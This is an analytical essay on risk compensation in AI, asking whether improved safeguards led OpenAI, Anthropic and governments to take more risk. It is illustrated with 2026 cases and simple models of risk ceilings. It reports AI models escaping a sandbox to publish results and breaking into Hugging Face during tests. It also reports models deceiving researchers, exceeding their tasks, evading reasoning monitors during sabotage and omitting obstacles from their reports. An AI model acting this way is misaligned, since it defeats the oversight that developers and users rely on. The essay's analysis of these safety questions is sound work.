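These results can't be meaningfully averaged and applied to AI safeguards because the studies measure different things. Georgic and Klaiber counted houses, Duchin and Sosyura measured financial risk, and Hagmann and colleagues measured opinions. Estimating the additional harm to expect from each result would require a separate calculation that depends on local facts. In the levee example, the same 50 percent increase in building offset 3 percent of the benefit in an established town and 17 percent on empty land.

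An AI safeguard could be closer to either, depending on whether the company already sells the model widely or has kept it in-house.

The size of the offset also depends on the kind of harm. The average loss can fall while the worst possible loss grows, as happens behind a levee, and with frontier AI people often care most about the worst possible loss.

Some of the cases also mix risk compensation with moral hazard. The rescued banks had more capital and perhaps hoped for another bailout, so their response was probably larger than it would be to a purely technical improvement.

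Aviation authorities could estimate how much a better altimeter would improve safety because they had measured aircraft heights and recorded mistakes over millions of flight hours. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI safeguards, so the safety gain before any offset, which is the denominator of the offset share, is unknown.

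## Have AI developers and governments taken more risk as safeguards improved?

We can't calculate an offset share for AI, but we can look for signs that people took more risk as safeguards improved. To show that a company or government compensated for a safety advance, we would need evidence of the advance, evidence of more risk-taking afterwards, and reason to think the extra risk-taking wouldn't have happened without the advance.

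A causal link between better safeguards and greater risk-taking is the hardest part to establish. AI companies release more powerful models every few months because they have learned to build them, customers want them and rivals are selling their own. Safeguards have improved over the same period, so safety and risk-taking would have risen together even if neither affected the other. The most convincing evidence would be a company holding back a finished model as too dangerous, then releasing it as soon as a new safeguard was ready. A written rule tying the release to the safeguard would also help. A company's own explanation is weaker evidence, because crediting a safeguard makes it look better than admitting that it released the model to avoid being beaten by a rival.

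Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's accounts of its own decisions in 2026, and outsiders have checked only part of it.

### Chatbots trained on human feedback

The oldest proposed example is training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. This makes chatbots more reliable, and some people who study AI risk suspect that it made companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

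The order of events fits the conjecture, since the technique came before the mass-market chatbots. But the training also made the product better, so companies had a commercial reason to use it anyway. They also didn't always wait for good behaviour before releasing a chatbot, as Microsoft showed with its Bing chatbot. To support the conjecture, we would need evidence such as meeting minutes showing that managers refused to release a chatbot because it was dangerous, and later changed their minds because of the new training.

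### Rules that allow release once safeguards are ready

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a written rule of the kind that would help. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company must do when a model reaches one. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes "Critical", the higher of the framework's two cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. The framework then calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

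If OpenAI follows this rule, a safety advance leads directly to development and releases that the rule would otherwise forbid, which makes risk compensation company policy. This needn't be reckless, because aviation regulators did much the same when they let aircraft fly closer together. But the regulators had a numerical limit on the risk, whereas OpenAI's test for releasing a model is its own judgment of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

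OpenAI has handled several thresholds this way. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans to strengthen its safeguards, test more, work with outside experts and tighten security. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since.

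In each case the models became more capable before the safeguards improved, whereas drivers got seat belts first and then decided how fast to go. Even so, the new safeguards caused the model's release if OpenAI would otherwise have kept it in-house. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have done that or decided that its old safeguards were good enough.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra was its first Critical model but said its strengthened safeguards were now good enough for release. It released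 Astra two days later.

OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems.

The Astra case meets most of the test for causation. A written rule blocked the release, OpenAI delayed parts of the work for several weeks, and it released the model once it judged the safeguards adequate. Demand and competition probably didn't change much in less than four weeks, so they don't explain the timing well, although they do explain why OpenAI wanted to release Astra at all. The model also may not have been finished in early August, in which case OpenAI would have needed some of those weeks anyway.

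It is less clear whether the release raised the risk. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of these requests, compared with 41 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers made the same number of attempts with each model, Astra would do more harm than Sol only if each success was about five times as damaging.

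Astra's developer may have taken more risk by releasing it, because Astra is much better at hacking than earlier models. It scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In a second test, which used more recently disclosed flaws, it also found and exploited two that were previously unknown. But the public version has filters in addition to the model's own refusals, and defenders can use Astra to find flaws before attackers do.

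The comparison also depends on Astra replacing Sol. If both are available, an attacker can choose whichever is more useful, so Astra's better refusal rate doesn't prevent any misuse already possible with Sol. Releasing Astra can then reduce misuse only by helping defenders.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to misbehave on its own. The company gave both models very hard hacking tasks, with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

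The same overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring, one of the safeguards that justified the release, therefore works less well on Astra than on its predecessor. A fall in flags is also weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model is better at avoiding them.

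OpenAI soon used Astra's protections again. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, to several groups of ChatGPT subscribers and to outside developers. According to Help Net Security, Terra costs half as much as its predecessor and a tenth as much per token as Astra. (A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word.)

A price that low should lead to far more use, and so more total harm if the same proportion of requests are dangerous. But most of the extra requests may be harmless, since OpenAI's own example of a job for Terra is copying invoices into accounting software. Competition also explains the price, because OpenAI advertises Terra as much cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards probably allowed OpenAI to sell a Critical model this widely, but it did so because of cheaper technology and competition.

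### A long-running model returns to work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model and monitored what it did. The model then behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post some results only to an internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they hit the same obstacle.

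OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions rather than each one alone. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access for its staff.

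There is a good case that the safeguards led OpenAI to restore access, because it did so only after testing them. Whether this counts as risk compensation depends on the baseline. Risk was higher than during the pause, when nobody was using the model, but probably lower than before the pause, when staff were using a similar model with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's later changes to the monitor could provide better evidence. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. The company says this did not weaken the safeguards and that it had seen no serious attempt to get around them in the several weeks after access resumed. If OpenAI later gives the model wider access or longer tasks because the monitor has worked well, that would be a clearer increase in risk-taking.

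### Did isolated test environments encourage riskier tests?

The July attack on Hugging Face began in tests that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous than ordinary use. To measure its models' maximum hacking ability, OpenAI reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the filters that protect the public versions (OpenAI, 2026). It relied on what it called a "highly isolated environment" to contain them.

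OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox. But it had not extended all the protections of its public products to these tests, and it wasn't running its monitors for written reasoning on them. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the company learned of the attack about a week after it happened.

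Leaving out the other protections meant relying heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in the public version of ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. Suppose a model attempts 1 attack in 1,000 runs with those protections and 100 without them. The sandbox would have to stop 99 of those 100 attacks to be as effective as the protections alone.

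OpenAI's trust in its sandbox probably made the tests possible, since it would hardly have let models with weakened refusals practise hacking on the open internet. But to show risk compensation, we would also need evidence that OpenAI ran less risky tests when its isolation was worse. A company that wants to measure a model's full ability has a reason to switch off the model's refusals however good the sandbox is.

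Better models also explain much of the increase in danger. A sandbox that would have held a model that gives up easily may fail against one that keeps trying for days. In that case, the danger grew even though OpenAI's staff were no more reckless than before.

The events of early July fit the theory more closely, because OpenAI repaired a safeguard and then resumed a dangerous activity that the repair had seemed to make safe. After the agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services, the security team blocked some of the ways the agents had gained access, later rebuilt the service, and allowed the hacking tests to resume. Within days the agents had found new ways to reach the internet.

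OpenAI only returned to its previous level of testing, though, and poor communication may explain that decision better than overconfidence in the repair. Another team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people handling the July outage didn't understand how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. If the right people had known about these signs, they might have kept the tests off.

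Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. This may be another case of a false sense of security, because staff who wrongly believe that a test is isolated will allow things they would otherwise forbid. But a configuration error can also let a model out of a test when staff have taken no extra risks. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the staff had dropped other precautions because they trusted the isolation.

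### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI took less risk after the Hugging Face attack. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before it resumed. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

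OpenAI paused training a second time in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

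OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and went beyond its assigned tasks. The company may have had commercial reasons too, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

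These events are evidence that AI companies don't always press ahead, but they are consistent with risk compensation. A company that slows down when its systems look more dangerous may well speed up when they look safer. Both pauses also ended after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, as we would expect if the safeguards determined how much risk it was willing to take.

The pauses suggest that OpenAI's restraint was small. Theory predicts a large offset only when fear of a disaster makes a developer do far less than it otherwise would. A two-week pause takes up about 4 percent of a year. If the hold on the largest training run began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it lasted less than six weeks, and smaller training runs continued. A safeguard that made all such interruptions unnecessary would give OpenAI only a little more time for training.

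Safety measures also slow OpenAI down when nothing has gone wrong. The company estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With 100 units of computing power, it can use about 83 for work and 17 for monitoring. If a more efficient monitor needed half as much computing power, the company could use 91 units for work, or 9 percent more. The work would be monitored just as well, but doing more of it would slightly increase the total risk.

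OpenAI seems to be holding back much more on Astra's hacking abilities. It has already built them but is keeping them from nearly all its customers because of the danger. If it could tell defenders from criminals more reliably, it might offer these abilities to many more people within days, without training anything new. OpenAI says it plans to expand access and reduce unnecessary interruptions as it adjusts the safeguards. This is a likely place for any large risk compensation at the company.

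### The model that replaced GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a dangerous model. At first sight this fits the theory well, because the company released a more capable model after improving its safeguards.

OpenAI's test results show little sign of the safety advance, however. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which says the company applied its "strongest safeguards yet". According to the report, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. In some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to trick into giving forbidden help, and adjusted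 the model's refusals in response.

The new model was also the first OpenAI had released to the public at its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore took a new kind of risk with a model that behaved about as well as the previous one, and relied on stronger controls around it. thezvi doubts those controls would be enough when they are most needed.

Competition could explain the release just as well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and advertised that it scored higher than Anthropic's most powerful model on a test of professional work. The stronger controls caused the release if OpenAI would otherwise have waited for them, but only reduced the risk if it would have released the model that week with weaker ones. The published accounts don't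 show which OpenAI would have done.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This would be risk compensation if the company had decided its safeguards were now so good that it no longer needed the pledge.

Competition seems a more natural explanation. Gan mentions an objection from inside the industry that a company may lose its commercial lead if it slows its research. If competition was the reason, Anthropic would have dropped the pledge even without progress on safety.

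If competition was the reason, Anthropic should be willing to slow down when its rivals do. If confidence in its safeguards was the reason, it should become more cautious when those safeguards fail, even if its rivals don't slow down. The events of 2026 don't distinguish very well between these explanations, because Anthropic and OpenAI had security failures at around the same time. Bloomberg reports that both companies have since said it would make sense to pace development.

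Dropping the pledge also creates no danger until Anthropic continues past a point where it would otherwise have paused. Until then, the company has not necessarily been less careful.

### Have governments relaxed?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the obvious place to look for evidence that a government has relaxed because companies seemed to have the risk under control. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Gan describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

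To show that the accord replaced a law, we would need to identify a law that officials would otherwise have passed, and preferably find a statement that the audits had made it unnecessary. A government that never meant to regulate doesn't give up a law by accepting a voluntary promise. The accord also followed a summer of AI agents breaking into other people's computers, so its timing doesn't suggest complacency about safety. These incidents seem to have increased the demand for rules, and in August members of Congress were stepping up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

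The accord could still reduce support for a law later, as the green energy nudge did for a carbon tax, because voluntary audits are also a cheap remedy. A good test would be what happens to bills such as the kill switch bill over the next year or two, and whether legislators who vote against them mention the audits.

One outside review shows why the audits may reassure politicians more than they should. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected the safeguards on its public products. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. A minister who knows only that outsiders have reviewed a company may assume its systems are now secure.

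The European Union has postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and policing. The delay loosens regulation, at least temporarily, but it is risk compensation only if officials agreed to it because AI had become safer. They might equally have agreed because companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, or because officials feared that European firms would fall behind.

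Some American states have added rules instead. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes legal duties on frontier model developers. The state passed it while safeguards were improving, so better safeguards don't always make governments less cautious. But one law can't show whether New York would have passed a stricter one if AI had seemed more dangerous.

### The cases together

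| Case | Safety advance | Risk-taking afterwards | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early chatbots | Training on human feedback | Companies released more capable models | Quite possibly, since the training also made a better product |
| OpenAI's long-running model | New tests and monitoring | Staff regained limited access | Probably not so soon |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stronger refusals and monitoring | OpenAI released its first Critical model, with some features restricted | Probably not so soon, if OpenAI follows its framework |
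| GPT-6.1 Terra | Astra's protections, used again | OpenAI sold a Critical model far more cheaply | A cheaper model probably, but perhaps not one at this level |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Stronger controls, but similar alignment results | OpenAI released a more capable model | Unclear, because competition also explains it |
| Tests before the Hugging Face attack | Isolated test environment | OpenAI ran hacking tests with other protections off | Not on the open internet, but no record of safer tests before |
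| OpenAI's training pauses | Came after the incidents | Less until training resumed | Incidents caused the pauses, and safeguards probably ended them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None, as tests found faults | Less, because OpenAI cancelled the release | The faults probably caused the cancellation |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | No clear link to one | Anthropic gave up a promise to pause | Probably, because of competition |
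| White House Accord | Voluntary controls and audits | No sign yet that it replaced a law | Can't tell without knowing what law would have passed |
| EU delay | No clear link to one | Companies got more time before their duties begin | Probably, if late standards or competition were the reason |

The strongest cases all involve a company that had already decided to wait for a safeguard. This is partly because waiting leaves a record. A company that never considered holding a model back has no delay to explain, and one that relaxes a precaution may not announce it.

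### People who stop checking

Customers may check an AI agent's work less as the agent improves. An agent can ask for approval before each sensitive action, but this is impractical when a task takes hours or days. OpenAI therefore has a monitor watch its long-running model, pause the work if something looks wrong, and ask the user whether to continue. It has put a similar system on Astra. Under these systems, users check the work only when there is an alarm.

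When a model becomes safer, each alarm is less worth checking because a smaller share of alarms are real. Suppose an agent does a million tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. The monitor catches 90 of these but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless tasks, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 112 is real. If a better model misbehaves half as often, roughly the improvement OpenAI reported for Astra in its simulation, only about 1 alarm in 223 is real.

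A careful user who checks every alarm would let through 10 bad tasks with the old model and 5 with the new one. But a user who gets tired of false alarms and clicks "continue" every time would let through all 50, so bad outcomes would rise from 10 to 50 instead of falling to 5, an offset share of 900 percent. Astra's design limits this for some customers, because OpenAI stops a task from another company's software when the monitor interrupts it.

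The same can happen with ordinary mistakes. On prompts designed to cause errors, the error rate fell from 53.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7 percent with GPT-6.1 Terra, at the lowest-effort setting that Help Net Security reports. Suppose a clerk gives the models invoices as difficult as those prompts and catches 90 percent of their mistakes. With the old model, 5.4 percent of the invoices end up wrong. With the new model, that falls to 1.7 percent if he keeps checking, but if he is so impressed that he stops, it rises to 16.7 percent, about three times the rate with the old model.

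Everyday invoices are much easier than prompts designed to cause errors, so the real rates should be far lower, though the comparison between them would be similar. A check that catches 90 percent of mistakes reduces errors as much as a tenfold improvement in the model would, so a clerk who drops the check after a threefold improvement ends up with more errors.

To measure this, a study would need to follow the same people before and after a model improves and record how often they let it act without review. Comparing new users with experienced ones isn't enough, because people who trust an agent are more likely to keep using it. Counting approvals isn't enough either, because an experienced programmer may stop approving every step but still watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which could be safer than clicking "approve" a hundred times without reading. The study would also need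 to count interruptions and, most importantly, mistakes that nobody caught.

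## Does this make safety research harmful, and what limits the effect?

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI want most of today's safety research to stop. Part of their case is risk compensation on a large scale. They argue that safety work reassures the public, which then lets AI companies build systems it would otherwise have opposed. They also have two complaints that don't depend on risk compensation, which are that safety research makes AI more capable and that it helps careless companies pull ahead.

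### Does safety work mainly reassure people?

An AI company needs other people's cooperation. After a disaster, its staff might leave, its customers might stop buying and regulators might close it down. Critics argue that a safety team weakens this outside restraint by fixing the faults that customers notice and making the company look responsible, so the company can keep building larger models without much opposition.

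This does more harm than good only if the team also fails to make the systems much safer. Some critics think it cannot succeed, because no one can control a general-purpose model that receives so many kinds of input and acts in so many settings. They point out that makers of medical devices and aircraft keep their machines safe by designing each one for a narrow use. If the critics are right, only limits on the size and use of AI models would work, and a public that feels safe is less likely to demand them.

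Defenders of safety teams expect some methods to work long enough for AI systems to help with the remaining safety research, even if those methods eventually fail. They also doubt that investors or politicians can tell a good safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, a mediocre team reassures them as much as a good one, so a talented researcher who joins it mainly adds actual safety. Any harm would then come from the company having a safety team at all, which the researcher couldn't prevent by turning down the job.

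A safety team can also alarm people, for instance by reporting that a model has become good at hacking. Critics reply that such reports are good advertising because they tell customers how powerful the model is. The dispute depends on how much safety teams reduce the danger and how much their work changes what outsiders will tolerate, but nobody has measured either.

Critics also worry that safety research will remove the visible failures from which the public learns about AI's risks. Today's systems mostly fail in obvious ways, and if researchers fix these failures, the remaining ones may be ones that nobody can foresee or repair. But a system can have obvious and hidden faults at the same time, so leaving the obvious ones in place doesn't remove the hidden ones. Engineers also tend to solve hard problems by solving easier versions first. Whether that approach works here depends on whether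 methods developed on today's models will work on much stronger ones.

The critics' case is strongest if only a complete solution would prevent a catastrophe from a very powerful system, and researchers are nowhere near finding one. A little more research would then hardly change the chance of catastrophe once someone builds that system. But it would make weaker products reliable enough to sell, which would pay for the powerful system and give its developer a good safety record to cite. If partial progress makes the eventual failure less likely or less severe, the same research is useful.

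Someone who can't tell which is true might continue the research for now because they think a research programme is easier to stop than to start. But stopping may be harder, because by then people earn their living from the programme.

### Capability gains and unequal caution

Critics also object that some safety research, such as training on human feedback, makes AI more useful and so helps companies earn money and build the next model. Defenders estimate that at least ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safer. If every safety researcher switched to capability work and was equally good at it, progress would speed up by less than 10 percent. For safety research to speed up capabilities by 50 percent as a side effect, each safety researcher would have to contribute at least five times as much to capabilities as someone working on them full time. That seems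 unlikely for the field as a whole, but an unusually useful technique could have that large an effect.

Guest and colleagues also think that accidental discoveries probably add little, because so many people are already looking for ways to make AI more capable. They suggest sometimes sharing a finding only with people who work on safeguards, but not in most cases, because fewer scientists can then check the finding or build on it.

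The complaint about unequal caution is newer. When no law requires a safety measure, careful companies that adopt it slow down and fall behind careless ones that ignore it. Better AI models also attract investment and help to build their successors, so a small lead can grow.

Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build a dangerous system first. The careful company's system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless one's 30 percent, so the average risk is 20 percent. A new set of tests cuts the careful company's risk to 5 percent, but slows the company so much that its chance of building the system first falls to 20 percent. The average risk rises to 25 percent, although neither company has become less careful.

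This argument depends on safety measures slowing companies down, while the complaint about capabilities depends on safety research speeding them up. One piece of research can't easily do both to the same company. A month of extra testing delays a release, for example, while training that makes a model more reliable improves the product. People who worry about unequal caution mostly want more work on laws that would bind every company, and would prefer not to cut safety research to make room for it.

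A more modest argument is that no technical advance is good in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it. A method for making AI obey its user also helps a user who is building something dangerous. Tools that reveal how a model works help its developer make the next one more powerful. On this view, researchers can continue their work, but they should work out what companies and governments will do with the results before they publish.

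Some researchers make an exception for work that demonstrates a danger, such as showing how easily someone can strip the safeguards from a public model. Publishing the demonstration warns everyone, but a company that kept it secret could use it to strip the safeguards itself.

### Would the company have gone ahead anyway?

Risk compensation alone makes a safety advance harmful only if the extra risk people take outweighs the protection the advance gives. This was far from the case with seat belts, although it probably happened with deposit insurance during the farm boom. For AI, whether an advance does harm depends mostly on whether the company would have gone ahead without it.

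Suppose a model would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if its developer released it. A new safeguard cuts this chance to 10 percent, and the developer then releases the model for certain. If the chance of release without the safeguard was 70 percent, the overall risk was 14 percent (0.7 × 20), so the safeguard lowered it to 10 percent. If the chance of release was only 30 percent, the overall risk was 6 percent, so the safeguard raised it to 10 percent.

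A safeguard helps if the probability that the developer would have gone ahead without it is greater than the remaining risk divided by the original risk. One that halves the danger helps if that probability was above 50 percent, and one that cuts the danger by 90 percent helps if it was above 10 percent. Weak safeguards are therefore the most likely to do harm, while a highly effective one is likely to help unless the developer was almost certain to hold back.

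OpenAI probably wouldn't have released GPT-6 Astra so soon without stronger safeguards, but it might well have released it later. If a safeguard only brings a release forward by a few months, it adds risk during those months and then reduces risk for as long as people use the model.

Critics and defenders can agree about how safeguards work and still disagree about whether to develop them, because they may disagree about whether public fear could stop companies from releasing AI systems. If it could, safeguards that ease the fear would cause a lot of risk compensation. They would cause little if competition will push companies to release almost anything anyway.

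### The least cautious company

Safety research can also show people how dangerous a system is, which matters most when several companies could release something similar. Suppose five companies have each built a model with a 20 percent risk of causing a disaster, and each will release its model only if it believes the risk is below 10 percent. If each independently has a 15 percent chance of wrongly believing this, the chance that at least one releases its model is 56 percent. Research that reduces each company's chance of making this mistake to 5 percent reduces the chance of a release to 23 percent.

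This reply assumes that the companies believe the research and that the least cautious company is mistaken about the danger. A company that knows the danger and accepts it won't change its mind because of a better estimate.

### What happens if the worried people leave?

Someone who thinks safety research is harmful could stop doing it or keep the results private. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, an online essay, criticises this choice. It argues that people who withdraw one by one can slow AI only a little, and that they leave their companies with fewer staff who worry about the risk. The essay distinguishes these individual decisions from government rules, which can bind everyone, and from agreements to slow down among companies that are already worried.

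The author expects fewer jobs for alignment researchers too, because the companies that worry about AI risk are the ones that hire them. Researchers elsewhere would have less access to the best models, and developers would be less likely to read their work. Governments also take warnings about AI more seriously when leading AI researchers give them, so if everyone who was worried left the field, the remaining experts would tell ministers that there was no need to slow down.

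A commenter on the essay accepts many of these drawbacks but points out that companies would also progress slightly more slowly without the people who left. The commenter prefers to decide case by case. People who join an AI company to promote caution should keep asking whether they are doing so, or whether their colleagues are changing their minds instead. If an idea would make AI more capable and others are bound to find it eventually, a researcher may also lose little by waiting until they do before discussing it openly.

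The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on alignment, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default. Its staff feared that their way of thinking would spread to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's work. The essay quotes a later judgment from inside the group that it had been too cautious, given how little evidence it had for this fear.

People who disagree about leaving mostly disagree about whether the next person to take the job would be less careful, and whether a careful person in that job can change anything. The essay's author thought that the first human-level AI would probably come from companies using the utmost caution. That is harder to believe after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the attack doesn't show that OpenAI would have been safer with fewer worried staff.

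Guest and colleagues, who named the dangerous valley, still consider alignment work extremely valuable. They are confident that governments and charities can avoid or reduce the problems enough for their support to do much more good than harm. This judgment is not based on measurement, and it assumes that funders choose projects carefully. They recommend that funders ask applicants to explain how a project would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, then have outside experts look for flaws in the explanation.

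### Which research is most likely to be offset?

Under the theory of risk compensation, funders should expect a smaller offset if developers need a long time to respond, if the research mainly protects systems they were going to deploy anyway, and if they don't overrate the research. The table applies these three tests to some common kinds of research, ordered from the smallest likely offset to the largest.

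| Research | Time developers need to respond | Systems it helps most | Danger of overrating it | Likely offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Days or weeks | Any system the test covers | High if models can recognise the test | Low, or negative if it reveals a danger |
| Misuse filter for a model already on sale | Days | One that people already use | Moderate, as users find ways around it | Low |
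| Misuse filter for a model held back as dangerous | Days | One that people can't yet use | Moderate | High |
| Alignment method for much stronger models | None after it comes into use | Ones that nobody has built | High, as nobody can test it properly yet | High if fear is holding developers back |

These rankings are judgments, because nobody has measured an offset share for any of the four.

Capability tests come first because they can make developers more cautious. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the company may restrict the model or keep it in-house. Tests are most harmful when they miss a danger and the company treats a pass as proof of safety.

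How much a misuse filter leads a company to take more risk depends more on how widely the model is already sold than on the filter itself. A company that already sells the model widely has little room to expand, though it might drop another precaution. But a company that held its model back because it lacked a filter could start selling it within days.

The lag before a developer responds to a safety advance is useful only if people are already safer during it. An alignment method for much stronger models may not be needed for years, and it protects nobody during that wait. The developer can plan around the method from the beginning and start using it on the same day as the more dangerous model.

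That doesn't make it the least valuable kind of research. Outsiders who do it are less likely to crowd out the companies' own work, and a method that makes a system much safer can still reduce the overall risk. Suppose a future system, if deployed, would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without the method and a 5 percent chance with it. By the break-even rule, the method helps if there was more than a 10 percent chance that someone would have deployed the system anyway. A method that cut the risk only to 40 percent would be much harder to justify, because the chance of deployment without it would have to be above 80 percent.

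### Limits on risk and on capability

A funder can only choose between projects, but a government can also limit how developers respond to safety advances. It could limit either the risk developers take or the capability of what they deploy, and a safety advance would have very different effects under each limit.

The next table shows the results of adding each kind of limit to the single-developer model when *k* = 1 and safety work doubles from 2 to 4. Before the doubling, capability was 1 and the risk was 39 percent.

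| Rule | Capability | Risk | Offset share | Developer's utility if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 53% | 178% | 4 |
| Risk must stay at or below 39% | 2 | 39% | 100% | 3 |
| Capability must stay at or below 1 | 1 | 22% | 0% | 2 |

The risk ceiling prevents a backfire but lets the developer offset the whole safety gain. The capability ceiling keeps the whole gain, but everyone gives up the benefits of a better system, which might include new medicines. A regulator could also lower the risk ceiling as safety improves. If it lowered the ceiling to 30 percent, capability would rise to about 1.4, and the developer would offset a little under half of the gain.

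A monthly limit on risk can also allow a large total risk over time. Gan considers a ceiling of about 4.9 percent a month for all companies together. If the risk stayed at that level for 30 months, the total chance of a catastrophe would be 77 percent.

### Risk ceilings and deadlines

A ceiling on risk may require a developer to wait, and a government that fears a foreign rival may not want to wait for long. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can promise to limit both risk and delay without knowing how well safety research will work.

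Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. People have a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI over that period. The regulator will accept 12 months of delay, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up if progress in the leading country stopped. The ceiling of 4.9 percent a month is about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, close to the 1 percent the AI Futures Project gives as an example.

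Without any safety research, merely operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. At that rate, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes about 17 months.

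The developer has 30 months, which is enough. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan estimates, even spending all 30 months on it would be too little, and the developer couldn't keep both promises under any rule.

That is the minimum, since it leaves no computing power for building the model. Gan also describes a plan that works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as estimated. The developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, then does the same development it would have done at full speed. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety. At that level of productivity, the plan cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent.

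Under the stricter plan, customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as estimated, a less strict plan would need only 7.5 months of safety work at the start. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, though still about half of the value over the first two years. At the estimated productivity, the less strict plan leaves an 8 percent risk and the stricter one 2 percent.

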